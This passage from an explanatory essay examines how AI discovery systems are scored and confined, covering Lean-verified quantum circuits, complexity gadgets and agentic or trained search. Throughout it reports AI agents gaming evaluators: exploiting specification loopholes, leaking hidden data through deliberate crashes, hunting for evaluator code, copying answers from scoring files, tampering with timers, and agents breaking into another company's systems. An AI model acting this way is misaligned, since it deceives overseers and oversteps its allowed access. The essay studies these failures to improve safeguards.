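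A held-out test avoids this requirement. When the winner is scored once on fresh data, the error in the new score did not influence its selection, so the expected result in the main example is 2.3 instead of 4.6. Hu and Tang scored the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions, which used about a tenth of the resources the search did. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

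The test stays unbiased only if nobody uses its results to choose among candidates. If a team tests the winners of 20 searches and publishes the best result, it has selected on the test data too. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents entered machine-learning competitions. Choosing their final entries by test score instead of validation score raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain was probably luck, since test scores are also noisy. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights in their final metric once, after the original weights led to too many missed attacks, and they report results for both sets of weights.

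When fresh data are scarce, people can limit how much each test reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) develops methods for this, one of which keeps the record of answers short. If a search makes no random choices and receives ten yes-or-no answers from the test set, it can end in at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so the bias cannot exceed that of choosing the best of those 1,024 outcomes. The drawback is that the searcher learns less from each test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) proposes compression as an explanation for why the bias stays small when AI research agents query the same validation data many times.

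Limiting the number of rounds requires no setup but may end a useful search early. With normal errors, stopping at 100 candidates instead of 1,000 lowers the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to 1.8. With the rare 10-point bug, stopping at 100 raises the expected quality from 1.0 to 1.6. A small trial run with a held-out test can help people decide when to stop.

None of these remedies ensures that the data represent future use. FunSearch's Weibull packing rule passed tests on its original distribution but failed on others, which is why it was useful that Google tested its scheduling rule on more recent jobs. Kramár and colleagues likewise tested probes on kinds of input that the probes' training had not covered.

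### Telling luck from an exploit

Unlike an exploit, a lucky score can come from an evaluator that rewards the right thing on average. Kramár and colleagues encountered an exploit when they used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that generates jailbreaks for testing their detectors. In early runs, some jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. The researchers changed the rule to count them as failures, and the search eventually raised the real success rate from 20% to 26%.

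More test requests would not have exposed this exploit, because an extremely long prompt can crash the server whatever the request. An experimenter can separate the possible causes of a high score with three checks:

1. Repeat the evaluation on the same data with new random numbers, retraining the candidate if necessary. If the score falls, luck in training or measurement explains at least part of it.
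2. Score the candidate on new data of the same kind. If the score falls only now, the candidate fits the original sample too closely. This may be luck, but the experimenter should also check whether the code contains memorized answers or recognizes the test inputs.
3. Measure the goal in another way, for example by reading the responses to the jailbreaks. If the score survived the other checks but the result is poor, the scoring rule is probably misspecified.

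If the score falls much more than the formula predicts from the measured noise, the experimenter should look for a bug, leaked data or a difference between the data sets. Checking several high-scoring candidates also helps, because descendants of a program that uses an exploit often use it too, whereas a program's lucky score does not carry over when its descendants are tested afresh.

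## Formal proof as the evaluator: quantum circuits and complexity theory

A proof covers every input, so it leaves no untested case for a search to exploit. In November 2026, Google researchers published programs for quantum computers that teams of Gemini 4 agents had designed (Shirobokov, Jaderberg et al., *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*). The researchers accepted only programs with a proof of correctness checked in Lean. This ruled out wrong solutions to the problems as written, but they still had to specify those problems correctly.

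### Programs that nobody can test

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. To simulate *n* qubits, an ordinary computer generally has to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers. One of the new programs uses 4,338 qubits, and 2⁴³³⁸ has 1,306 digits. No existing quantum computer can run the program either.

Quantum circuits are sequences of operations called gates. Some are easier to check because they mostly do ordinary arithmetic. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, used an evolutionary search to design eight such circuits. On seven of the tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer of the gates that need the most resources than the best earlier ones. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) describes the setup, in which the model received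 specifications in plain language and an automatic evaluator scored its designs. But Gu and colleagues point out that testing general circuits can take exponentially long. Google wanted to improve simulations of many interacting particles, which need general circuits.

### A Lean file with blanks

The largest reduction for a scientific simulation was in a program from fusion research. Hydrogen fuel keeps burning only if the fast helium nuclei it produces give enough of their energy back to it. The program simulates one such nucleus moving among 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons. Researchers would run it 500 times to estimate how quickly the nucleus slows down.

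Shirobokov and colleagues wrote this task as a Lean file with blanks, which the agents had to fill in with:

- the number of extra qubits for intermediate results
- the circuit
- its claimed cost
- a proof that the circuit does what the specification requires
- a proof that its cost is as claimed

The circuit's output must be within a distance of 0.01 of the correct quantum state for every physically possible state of the electrons and every arrangement of the protons. The circuit must also return the extra qubits to 0.

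A circuit's cost is *Q* × *T*, where *Q* is the number of qubits and *T* is the number of T gates, which take a lot of resources to run on error-corrected machines. A circuit with 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates has a cost of 369,800. Many other gates add nothing to the cost.

The agents could edit the files they worked with, so they could have weakened a theorem or added a convenient assumption. A separate program therefore rechecked every submission in a clean environment. It confirmed that the theorems and definitions matched a frozen copy of the specification, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that no blanks remained.

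Circuits are scored by the resources they use, and a circuit is accepted only if it has a complete formal proof. This avoids having to score incomplete proofs, which FunSearch's developers saw as an obstacle. A search can start from a proved circuit that uses many resources and reduce them in small steps. Agents also used rough estimates and simulations to decide what to try, but these did not count as results.

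Several teams worked on each problem. They shared proved circuits and notes on dead ends through a wiki, and discussed unproved ideas at online conferences every four hours. The researchers estimate that, once both channels were in use, 39% of the cost reduction in the three scientific simulations came from ideas that passed between teams. A team could build on another's circuit without reviewing it because the checker had already confirmed the proof.

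### The gains and their baselines

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290× |
| Fusion | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× |
| Light-driven chemistry | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× |
| Drug-metabolizing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49× |

For fusion, the number of error-corrected qubits fell from 5,650 to 4,338, and the number of T gates per run from about 959 billion to 106 billion. Most of the gain came from a shortcut based on the Pauli exclusion principle, which allows at most two electrons, with opposite spins, at any point. To calculate part of the force between particles, the simulation needs the value of 1 − *n*, where *n* is the number of electrons at a point. The circuit uses cos(π*n*/2) instead, which has the same value when *n* is 0, 1 or 2. It would give 0 instead of −2 for three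 electrons, but the exclusion principle rules that case out.

Like the shortcut in AlphaEvolve's encryption code, this one is safe only for a limited range of inputs. But here the agents had to prove that the limit holds by showing that three electrons never occupy the same point in any state the specification covers. The checker would have rejected the circuit without that proof.

Lean verified the new circuits' resource requirements, but not the earlier figures that the researchers compared them with. The 290-fold gain is the least secure. Its baseline is a 2018 design that is also about eight times less accurate than the new circuit. In a footnote, Shirobokov and colleagues say a newer component could cut the baseline's requirements by up to a factor of three, which would reduce the gain to roughly 100-fold. They did include later improvements in the chemistry and enzyme baselines, which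 halved the published figure for the enzyme.

Proof also contributed little to the arcsine result. That circuit can use gates that an ordinary computer simulates easily, so the agents first searched with fast tests. According to the appendix, this search lowered the cost from 108 million to 498,168. Agents using Lean then lowered it to 415,200 with gates that the tests could also have checked, and to 369,800 with gates that the tests could not check. Only this last 11% reduction required proof, whereas the fusion circuit could not be checked by testing at any stage.

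### Errors in the specification

Shirobokov and colleagues report that agents exploited loopholes in the specifications. One agent used the way the specification counted Toffoli gates, each worth four T gates, to lower the score without improving the circuit. The result was a valid proof of a theorem about the wrong quantity. Researchers and agent teams closed such loopholes by revising the specifications. The paper doesn't report how many they found or how long each went unnoticed.

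The enzyme problem shows how easily a specification can allow a trivial answer. The circuit has to estimate the energy of a molecule. If the specification covered only the lowest energy state, a circuit with no gates could pass by always returning a constant close to the right energy, much like the GPU kernel that wrote out a constant instead of computing a convolution. The researchers therefore required the same circuit to work for every state within 0.1 hartree (a unit of energy) of the lowest, with a typical error of at most 0.001 hartree, which no constant can achieve across that range.

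A specification can also be too strict. The chemistry specification requires the right result for every input state, including physically impossible ones, because the published baseline did. That rules out shortcuts like the one in the fusion circuit. Shirobokov and colleagues write that agents "cannot optimize beyond" the specification. People are less likely to notice an unnecessary requirement than a loophole, because the requirement only makes the best result worse, while a loophole may produce a suspiciously good one.

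People also chose how to measure the resources a circuit uses. Early machines will probably be limited more by qubits than by gates, and the fusion gain is only 1.3-fold when measured in qubits alone. The new scientific circuits use fewer of both, so they would still be better under a different weighting of the two. But the measure leaves out the layout of the machine and the possibility of running T gates in parallel. In a fifth task, searching a list with several queries at once, the agents reduced the expected number of query rounds by a factor of up to 2.57. That score does not count any other operations, and the theorem applies only to sufficiently large lists.

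A proof also does not make a program useful. Researchers expect early error-corrected machines to perform roughly one million operations, and the fusion circuit needs about 100,000 times that many T gates per run. Ordinary computers can already solve the simplified enzyme model, but this has not settled which of the enzyme's states has the lowest energy, because the parts of the molecule that the model leaves out affect the energy by more than the difference between the states. The researchers expect their improvements to carry over to larger models.

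The chemistry program isn't ready to run. It contains more than three million rotations, and the Lean proof shows that suitable rotations exist and how many gates they need, but doesn't list them. Nobody has computed them for a circuit of this length. The baseline's rotations haven't been computed either, so the comparison is fair, but an evaluator that ran its candidates could not have accepted either program.

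### Gadgets for proving that approximation is hard

Proof can also play a more limited role in a search, where people write most of an argument and the search improves one finite part. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve this way in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* to show that some problems are hard to solve even approximately.

One of the problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide the points of a graph into four groups so that as many lines as possible connect different groups. The best known fast algorithm guarantees at least 85.7% of the maximum. Complexity theorists want to know how high that figure could go, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast algorithm.

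They often answer such questions with gadgets, which translate small pieces of a problem already known to be hard into pieces of another. A classic gadget translates the condition "*a* or *b* or *c* is true" into ten shorter conditions, using a helper variable *z*:

- *a*; *b*; *c*; *z*
- not both *a* and *b*; not both *b* and *c*; not both *a* and *c*
- *a* or not *z*; *b* or not *z*; *c* or not *z*

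If the original condition holds, the best choice of *z* satisfies exactly seven of the ten. If it fails, no choice satisfies more than six. There are only 16 combinations of values, so a reader can check this by hand.

Suppose there are 1,000 original conditions, and it is hard to determine whether all of them can hold together or at most 900 can. After the translation, the maximum number of short conditions that can hold together is 7,000 in the first case and at most 6,900 in the second. A fast algorithm that always came within 1% of the maximum would distinguish the two cases, so approximating the new problem that closely must also be hard.

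A gadget is finite, but the theorem covers problems of every size. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, call the step from the gadget to the theorem "lifting". People prove once that any gadget with certain properties gives a general theorem, so the evaluator only has to check that the gadget has those properties.

AlphaEvolve's gadget for MAX-4-CUT is a graph with 19 points, in which some pairs are joined by as many as 1,429 parallel lines. The system also found gadgets for MAX-3-CUT and for the traveling salesman problem, in which a route must visit every point at the lowest total distance:

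| Problem | Best fast algorithm | Earlier hardness bound | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-4-CUT | 0.857 | 0.9883 | 0.987 |
| MAX-3-CUT | 0.836 | 0.941 | 0.9649 |
| Traveling salesman | just under 1.5 | 117/116 | 111/110 |

A lower hardness bound is stronger for the two cut problems, while a higher one is stronger for the traveling salesman problem, where the bound is a ratio of a route's length to the shortest possible length. The MAX-3-CUT result improves on earlier results that used gadgets, but not on the record, which came from another method. For all three problems, a wide gap remains between what the algorithms achieve and the hardness bounds.

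The MAX-4-CUT figure also seems to contain a slip, which checking the gadget by computer would not catch. The figure should be the ratio of two shares that the theorem gives as 0.9238 and 0.9349, but that ratio is about 0.9881. That value would still beat the earlier bound, though only by about 0.0002.

AlphaEvolve also searched for highly regular networks called Ramanujan graphs with unusually large cuts (divisions into two groups). Finding the largest cut takes exponential time, so Nagda and colleagues had each candidate supply both a graph and a cut. The evaluator then only had to check the graph and count the lines between the groups, which let the search handle graphs of up to 163 points, compared with 12 in earlier work.

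The resulting bounds concern how well a fast algorithm can certify that a random graph has no large cut. For random graphs with four lines at each point, the new graph implies that no fast algorithm can certify a limit below 91.1% of the lines, up from 87.5%. The researchers also proved, without AlphaEvolve, that a fast algorithm can certify a limit of 91.6%. The 91.1% bound depends on an unproved conjecture, so checking the graph is not enough to prove it.

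### A checker that the search wrote itself

The MAX-4-CUT gadget was harder to check. There are about 275 billion ways to divide 19 points into four groups, and a simple checker has to go through them all. Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write a faster one. A candidate checker scored higher if it could handle larger graphs in an average of one second. The best checker was 10,000 times as fast as the original on the final gadget, mainly because it stopped exploring a set of divisions once none of them could beat the best one found so far.

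The researchers write that their biggest challenge was keeping AlphaEvolve from producing a checker that was faster but wrong. They compared each candidate's answers on artificial graphs with the known answers, and used a separate language model to assess whether the code was correct. Each test alone let wrong checkers through, but the two together were enough, as far as the researchers could tell from reading the code.

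The original checker was too slow to supply the known answers for larger graphs, so earlier evolved checkers supplied them. If one of those checkers made an error, later checkers could therefore be tested against a wrong answer. The artificial graphs might also differ from the unusual ones that a search for gadgets produces.

If the fast checker abandons a family too early and misses the best division where the maximum is supposed to be low, the gadget looks better than it is. The search would favor such mistakes, just as other searches favor lucky measurement errors.

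Nagda and colleagues rechecked the final gadgets with the slow original checker, which was practical because there were only a few. The recheck would reject any gadget that the evolved checker had overrated, so an error in the evolved checker could not lead to a false theorem. It could still make them miss a discovery, because the recheck could not recover a good gadget that the evolved checker had underrated.

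An independent check matters more when a search helps to write its own evaluator. Confinement depends on a check that people wrote themselves, and they would no longer have relied on one if they had kept only the evolved checkers.

### Proof during the search or after it

Google's quantum agents had to prove each circuit correct before it counted, whereas Nagda and colleagues left the full check until the end. Formal checking came even later for the Kakeya construction, because AlphaProof formalized the proof only after AlphaEvolve had found the construction.

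Postponing the proof makes the search faster. Tests of the arcsine circuits took seconds, while agents had to write a new proof for each improved circuit. Lean files also grew so long that some updates were accepted to the wiki mainly because they shortened the code. But a search that postpones proof may use its whole budget on a claim that is false, or one that is true but that nobody manages to prove. It is also limited to candidates that can be scored by an evaluator that needs less computation, which would have excluded the fusion circuit.

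A later proof may also cover less than the original claim. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents formalized known quantum attacks on two widely used encryption systems. For one attack, the formal version has the same number of qubits and resource-intensive gates as the published estimate. But it proves only that the attack succeeds with a probability of at least 2/3, while the published probability was close to 1. Lean cannot check whether the formal statements match the sources, so people reviewed this.

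Mistakes in translation can go undetected. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that when AI translates a proof into Lean and Lean accepts it, the original proof in ordinary language may still be wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report defects in the data sets used to test Lean provers. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) cites both papers.

The timing does affect how likely a search is to exploit such mistakes. When people formalize a result after the search has finished, the search cannot have exploited errors in the formal statement. When the specification guides the search, the agents make thousands of attempts to improve the score under its exact wording, and they are likely to find a flaw like the one in the Toffoli count. Researchers can then repair the flaw if they notice that the score improved for the wrong reason.

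## Proposers that run experiments or are trained on the score

FunSearch's model received two short functions and returned a third. It could not run its own code, and its weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) stayed the same throughout the search. Newer systems remove one of these limits. Some use agents, like those that designed Google's quantum circuits, which can run programs and use other tools between attempts. Others train the proposer on its scores during the search. Both changes can produce better programs, but they also give the search new ways to exploit an evaluator.

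### Agents that test their own ideas

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, describe an evolutionary search in which a language model agent runs each island and keeps a record of its work throughout. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Edit the candidate program.
2. Write and run analysis scripts that experiment on the candidate, up to ten times.
3. Submit the candidate for a formal score.
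4. Read the score and a list of the best programs so far, and decide what to build on.

One test used FunSearch's packing task with 120 items of uniformly distributed sizes. The agents knew this distribution but could not see the 100 sequences that the evaluator used, so they had to generate their own test data. Peng and colleagues compared the system with OpenEvolve and with a version of itself that could not run scripts. They ran each method five times with each of three inexpensive models. On the public collection that FunSearch's developers had also used, the averages for the three models fell in these ranges:

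| Method | Excess bins |
|---|---|
| Best fit | 5.8% |
| FunSearch's rule | 5.3% |
| OpenEvolve | 5.0% to 5.5% |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 5.1% to 5.6% |
| AgenticEvolve | 2.9% to 4.1% |

Without experiments, the agents did about as well as OpenEvolve, so the gain seems to come from the experiments rather than from the long memory or the freedom to choose parents. A second task, deciding which job a machine in a workshop should do next, gave a similar result.

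The first program that one agent submitted illustrates how experiments help. The agent simulated best fit on 400 sequences of its own and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units free, which no item can use. It then estimated *U*(*L*), the space that will probably still be empty at the end in a bin that now has *L* units free. For an item of size *s*, its rule picks the bin with the highest value of

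*U*(*L*) − *U*(*L* − *s*)

with a slight preference for tight fits. Suppose again that an item of size 60 arrives and the only open bin has 75 units free. Using that bin would raise its expected waste from 9.0 to 11.1 units, while a new bin's expected waste would change only from 9.2 to 9.0. The rule therefore opens a new bin, as FunSearch's does. On the evaluator's sequences, this first submission had an excess of 5.39%, against 6.55% for best fit and 6.10% for FunSearch's rule.

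On average, AgenticEvolve needed 3 to 26 formal evaluations to match what OpenEvolve achieved in up to 180 attempts. But its runs cost $0.60 to $4.48, several times as much as runs without experiments. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the simpler version would catch up if the same money were spent on more evaluations.

AgenticEvolve was also tested on 12 problems that required recovering a formula from data, which its agents could see this time. In one run per problem, it recovered 11 formulas, apart from negligible extra terms, and the version without experiments recovered six. One formula, for population growth, contained a cycle whose frequency the evaluator's fitting routine could not find. AgenticEvolve's agents scanned possible frequencies themselves, and two of the three submitted the exact form on their first attempt. Without experiments, an agent had to guess frequencies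 through repeated submissions and succeeded on the 107th submission.

The rule for choosing the final formula was slightly misspecified. It scored each formula by its reduction in error compared with the next simpler one, so the simplest formula always scored zero. On five problems, the rule selected a longer formula over an exact one, although the longer formula's advantage was only rounding noise.

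### Audits of access to the evaluation data

Peng and colleagues ran the agents' code as ordinary programs, without a sandbox to block access to other files. The agents had instructions to stay within their own directory, but the operating system did not enforce them.

In an early run on the population problem, in which the agent was not allowed to run experiments, a candidate program crashed and the error message revealed the evaluator's location. Later candidates found the data file, scanned the frequencies and returned the results in further error messages, which gave the agent back the experiments that the researchers had taken away. The frequency they found then spread to the other two islands. The breach made the comparison between runs with and without experiments unfair, though it did not make the formula wrong. The researchers shortened the error messages, blocked programs that tried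 to open files, and repeated the runs without experiments.

They then audited the code, output and written reasoning from the reported runs. They found no case in which an agent had obtained hidden data, but several agents had tried:

- Three analysis scripts tried to reconstruct hidden test data, for example by trying out random seeds. One agent reported success, but only 1.1% of its numbers matched, about what chance would give.
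- Two runs without experiments deliberately crashed programs to get information out through error messages. One of them had simulated about 150 packing rules on its own data during the evaluation.
- After an error message revealed the evaluator's location, one agent searched the computer for its source code and tried to load it. Both attempts failed, and the agent did not try again.

Such attempts were uncommon. In the packing and workshop runs, 120 error messages revealed the evaluator's location, and no program used it. But an audit can find only what was recorded, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the limits would require a sandbox.

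Candidates can also tamper with a score without access to any files. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* quotes an AlphaEvolve user whose search had produced a new kind of list with its own definition of length, so code that checked the length would get whatever value the candidate returned. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads every candidate that passes the evaluator. Vesper bars candidates flagged as exploits from becoming parents, so detected exploits don't spread.

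### Google's agent teams

Google offers teams of agents in Antigravity, its programming environment. On August 31, Google (2026) announced that these teams had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, one with a proof checked in Lean, and had sped up widely used open-source code. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* reported more results on November 13, all from collaborations with human experts.

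According to KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), automatic checkers determine which of the agents' attempts work. These can be test suites, simulators, Lean or measurements of hardware performance. When agents translate a large program into another language, they can start on a part only after the parts it depends on compile, and the result must pass the original tests. These rules are meant to stop agents from inserting dummy parts or rewriting tests until they pass.

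In two weeks, agents translated the remaining three quarters of Zircon, the core of an operating system, into about 800,000 lines of Rust. The new code passes all of Zircon's unit tests and starts on real hardware. That is impressive, but GenProg's patches also passed their tests, and few people could review this much code for errors the tests miss.

In a second project, agents rewrote a video decoder so that its output matched the original's bit for bit. The first version was four times slower, because the check for matching output did not measure speed. After the agents received a speed target and tools for measuring performance, they made the decoder 20% to 30% faster than the original.

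### Training on a single problem

AgenticEvolve's agents can learn from their notes, but the underlying model does not change. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which trains the model during the search. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. A run has 50 rounds and costs about $500. In each round, the model writes 512 programs that build on earlier solutions, the evaluator scores them, and the system adjusts the model's weights.

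Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent program. TTT-Discover therefore gives a program with score *R* the weight

*w* = exp(*βR*) / average of exp(*βR*)

where the average covers programs written from the same starting point, and *β* sets how strongly training favors the best. Programs with weights above 1 become more likely and those with weights below 1 less likely, although a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original state. Suppose three programs score 1, 2 and 3. With *β* = 2, their weights are 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60. Training for the average would treat the middle program as neutral, but here the model moves away from it too.

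Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on three mathematical bounds. One comes from an Erdős problem about splitting a list of whole numbers into two halves so that no difference between a number in one half and a number in the other occurs too often. The other two, called autocorrelation inequalities, concern how a function overlaps with shifted mirror images of itself.

| Method | Erdős (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
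|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Best of 25,600 independent programs | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on two bounds, lost on the third, and tied on packing 26 circles. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because the systems used different models and probably different amounts of computation. On the Erdős problem, even independent attempts without training beat AlphaEvolve.

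A test on a GPU kernel gives better evidence. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched off training, the reuse of earlier programs, or both, and measured the best running time:

| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 5,352 microseconds | 2,061 microseconds |
| With training | 5,274 microseconds | 1,203 microseconds |

Training alone achieved almost nothing, but training combined with reuse produced a faster kernel than the best human one, which ran in 1,371 microseconds. These results come from one task, with one run per setting.

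Experts who reviewed the results also raised concerns that the scores did not capture. The organizers of the kernel competition noted that the winning kernel stores numbers at lower precision. The task allows this, but it could make calculations unstable in full applications. The biologist Eric Sun warned that better scores for a program that removes noise from genetic data may not lead to new biological insights.

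Later results conflict on whether the weights need to change. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) kept the model fixed and gave it written lessons from earlier attempts. This beat training in every setting tested, and in one comparison it used less than a fifth as much computation. But *HarnessTTT* (2026) found an advantage in training. It trains one model to write programs that direct a second, fixed model, and it got better results sooner by updating the first model's weights than by updating its context.

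Search with fixed model weights also continues to produce new mathematics at low cost. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to place as many 1s as possible in a grid without any three rows and three columns having 1s at all nine of their intersections. They settled the maximum for three grid sizes, at less than $30 each. They also tested seven sizes with known maximums, and the search reached the maximum for four of them.

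### How an exploit can outlast its program

If a fixed model writes a program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, people can repair the evaluator, delete the program and its descendants, and start again with the same model. If the model is being trained on the score, deleting the program is not enough, because training has made the model more likely to write similar ones. To undo this, people have to restore the weights from before the exploit first earned a reward, and they may not know when that was.

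TTT-Discover's emphasis on the highest score could make this worse. If a fourth program in the example above exploited a bug and scored 10, it would receive nearly all the weight. The system adjusts *β* to limit each step, but the exploit would still gain the most.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of a flawed evaluator. After only 320 responses, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, up from 69.5%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened in all five repetitions. But more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so training amplified an existing exploit more than it discovered a new one.

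Exploits can also develop during training. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which confused the language model judging it, until the researchers added a check on style. A more accurate evaluator helps but may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a judge that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the points the model newly earned during training.

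There is some evidence that such habits carry over to other tasks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on a single mathematics problem made a model better at others, and an exploit might spread in the same way. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites *School of reward hacks*, which found that learning to exploit harmless tasks led to misaligned behavior elsewhere. None of these experiments tested a discovery system, so it is not known how often one would pick up a lasting exploit.

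TTT-Discover limits the damage an undetected exploit can do, because its trained weights serve only one problem and people can discard them afterward. If Google trained later models on AlphaEvolve's results, as Novikov and colleagues suggest, an exploit among those results could influence a model that people use for many other purposes. Cap sets and matrix multiplication methods would be safer training material than GPU kernels, because an exact check can remove false results before training.

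### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In their reconstruction, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents were trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

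The setting was very different from that of a discovery system such as FunSearch, because the evaluation required hacking skills and the agents could reach outside systems, whereas FunSearch's model could only return a function. AgenticEvolve's agents had far fewer tools than the agents in the incident, yet a few of them also searched for the evaluator. The incident shows that agents working toward a score may target the system that computes it if they can reach it. Checking their final answers would not prevent harm they cause while working.

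## What confinement limits and what it leaves open

The case for confinement is that people don't need to trust an AI if they can check its outputs themselves. This conclusion depends on four premises. Each has held in some searches and failed in others:

| Premise | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer affects the world only through candidates | FunSearch's model could only return a function | In July 2026, agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems |
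| The evaluator is beyond the proposer's reach | A separate program rechecked Google's quantum circuits in a clean environment | GPU kernels could pass by leaving the right answer in shared memory |
| A candidate that passes has the checked property | Matrix multiplication methods had to match every cell exactly | Polygons passed with distances that were only nearly equal |
| Anything with that property is acceptable to use | Any valid cap set is harmless | A packing rule did well on one kind of data and very badly on others |

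### Effects before the verdict

An evaluator has to run a candidate to score it, so a candidate can do damage before anyone knows whether it passes. In the jailbreak search by Kramár and colleagues, prompts crashed servers during scoring. A sandbox with strict limits on memory, time and network access can prevent most of this damage, while refusing to use bad outputs comes too late to prevent it.

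Agents have more ways to act, and they may look for others. One of the packing agents that Peng and colleagues audited deliberately caused an error to test whether the error's text would come back to it, then used error messages to get results out. This did no harm, but it shows that a channel meant for debugging can carry other information.

The proposer can also affect the world through people who read its explanations. A capable AI might use its comments to persuade an engineer to loosen a check or to use a program that had failed. None of the searches in the earlier sections shows this happening, and passing on only the checked object, without the comments, would avoid it. But people would then lose comments like those that exposed the plan to manipulate the guards in the logic puzzle.

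### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

*SOL-ExecBench* reports rejecting 589 kernel submissions, or 14.5% of the total, as exploits. Of these, 134 replaced functions such as the timer, and 100 hid work from the timer. The largest group, 259 kernels, did not tamper with the evaluator but calculated with too little precision.

Simple barriers can greatly reduce exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to find certain records in a large log. OpenAI's o3 instead copied the answers from a file that belonged to the scoring program. When Thaman removed the file from the agent's workspace, o3 solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, such changes lowered the share of runs with exploits from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the success rate.

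Even when the evaluator runs on a separate machine, agents can learn about the hidden test from its scores. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes agents that submitted both possible answers to a hidden test question and kept the one that scored higher. If a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and returns an exact score, an agent can learn every answer in 101 submissions by changing one answer at a time. Reporting scores less precisely or less often slows this down, but it also gives less guidance to a search that isn't trying to extract the answers.

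### Passing without the property

If an exact evaluator has no bugs, any candidate that passes has the property it checks for. Tests don't guarantee this. For example, KernelBench accepts a kernel if its output is within a fixed distance of the right answer, 0.0001 for ordinary precision and 0.01 for lower precision. If all the right answers are closer to zero than that, a kernel can pass by returning zeros. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two kernels that exploited this tolerance.

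Stricter tests leave smaller gaps. Among the 453 fast kernels that survived the checks by Zhang and colleagues, one language-model reviewer flagged eight for using algebra that is wrong in general, though their outputs stayed within tolerance on all the test data. These seem to be ordinary mistakes, but on other data they would cause the same trouble as deliberate exploits.

Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve have had similar problems. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search in algebraic geometry in which an apparently perfect score could come from weak tests or a defect in the scoring. The evaluator also recorded how often a candidate violated the desired behavior at each stage, which let the researchers notice such cases.

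### The worst output that can pass

The last premise says that anything with the checked property is acceptable to use. To test it, people have to consider every output that could pass, including ones that no search has produced. If harm(*x*) is the harm that would result from using output *x*, the relevant quantity is

*W* = the largest value of harm(*x*) among all *x* that pass

The worst program that passes a test can be much worse than a typical one. Suppose a million programs pass, and one of them deletes its users' files. A program drawn at random would almost certainly be safe. But a search doesn't draw at random, and it could find the dangerous program if the proposer tried to produce it or if deleting files improved the score. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports a run in which the highest-scoring candidate was the one that broke a scientific model.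 The score was an average over many kinds of input, so gains on some hid a serious failure on others.

Three outputs from earlier sections have very different worst cases:

| Output | What the check or design guarantees | Worst output that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set | No three of the 512 points lie on a line | Another valid set |
| Ranking of machines | Every job goes to a machine that can run it | A ranking that always picks the worst suitable machine |
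| Kernel tested on samples | The output is close enough on the tested inputs | A program that does anything at all on other inputs |

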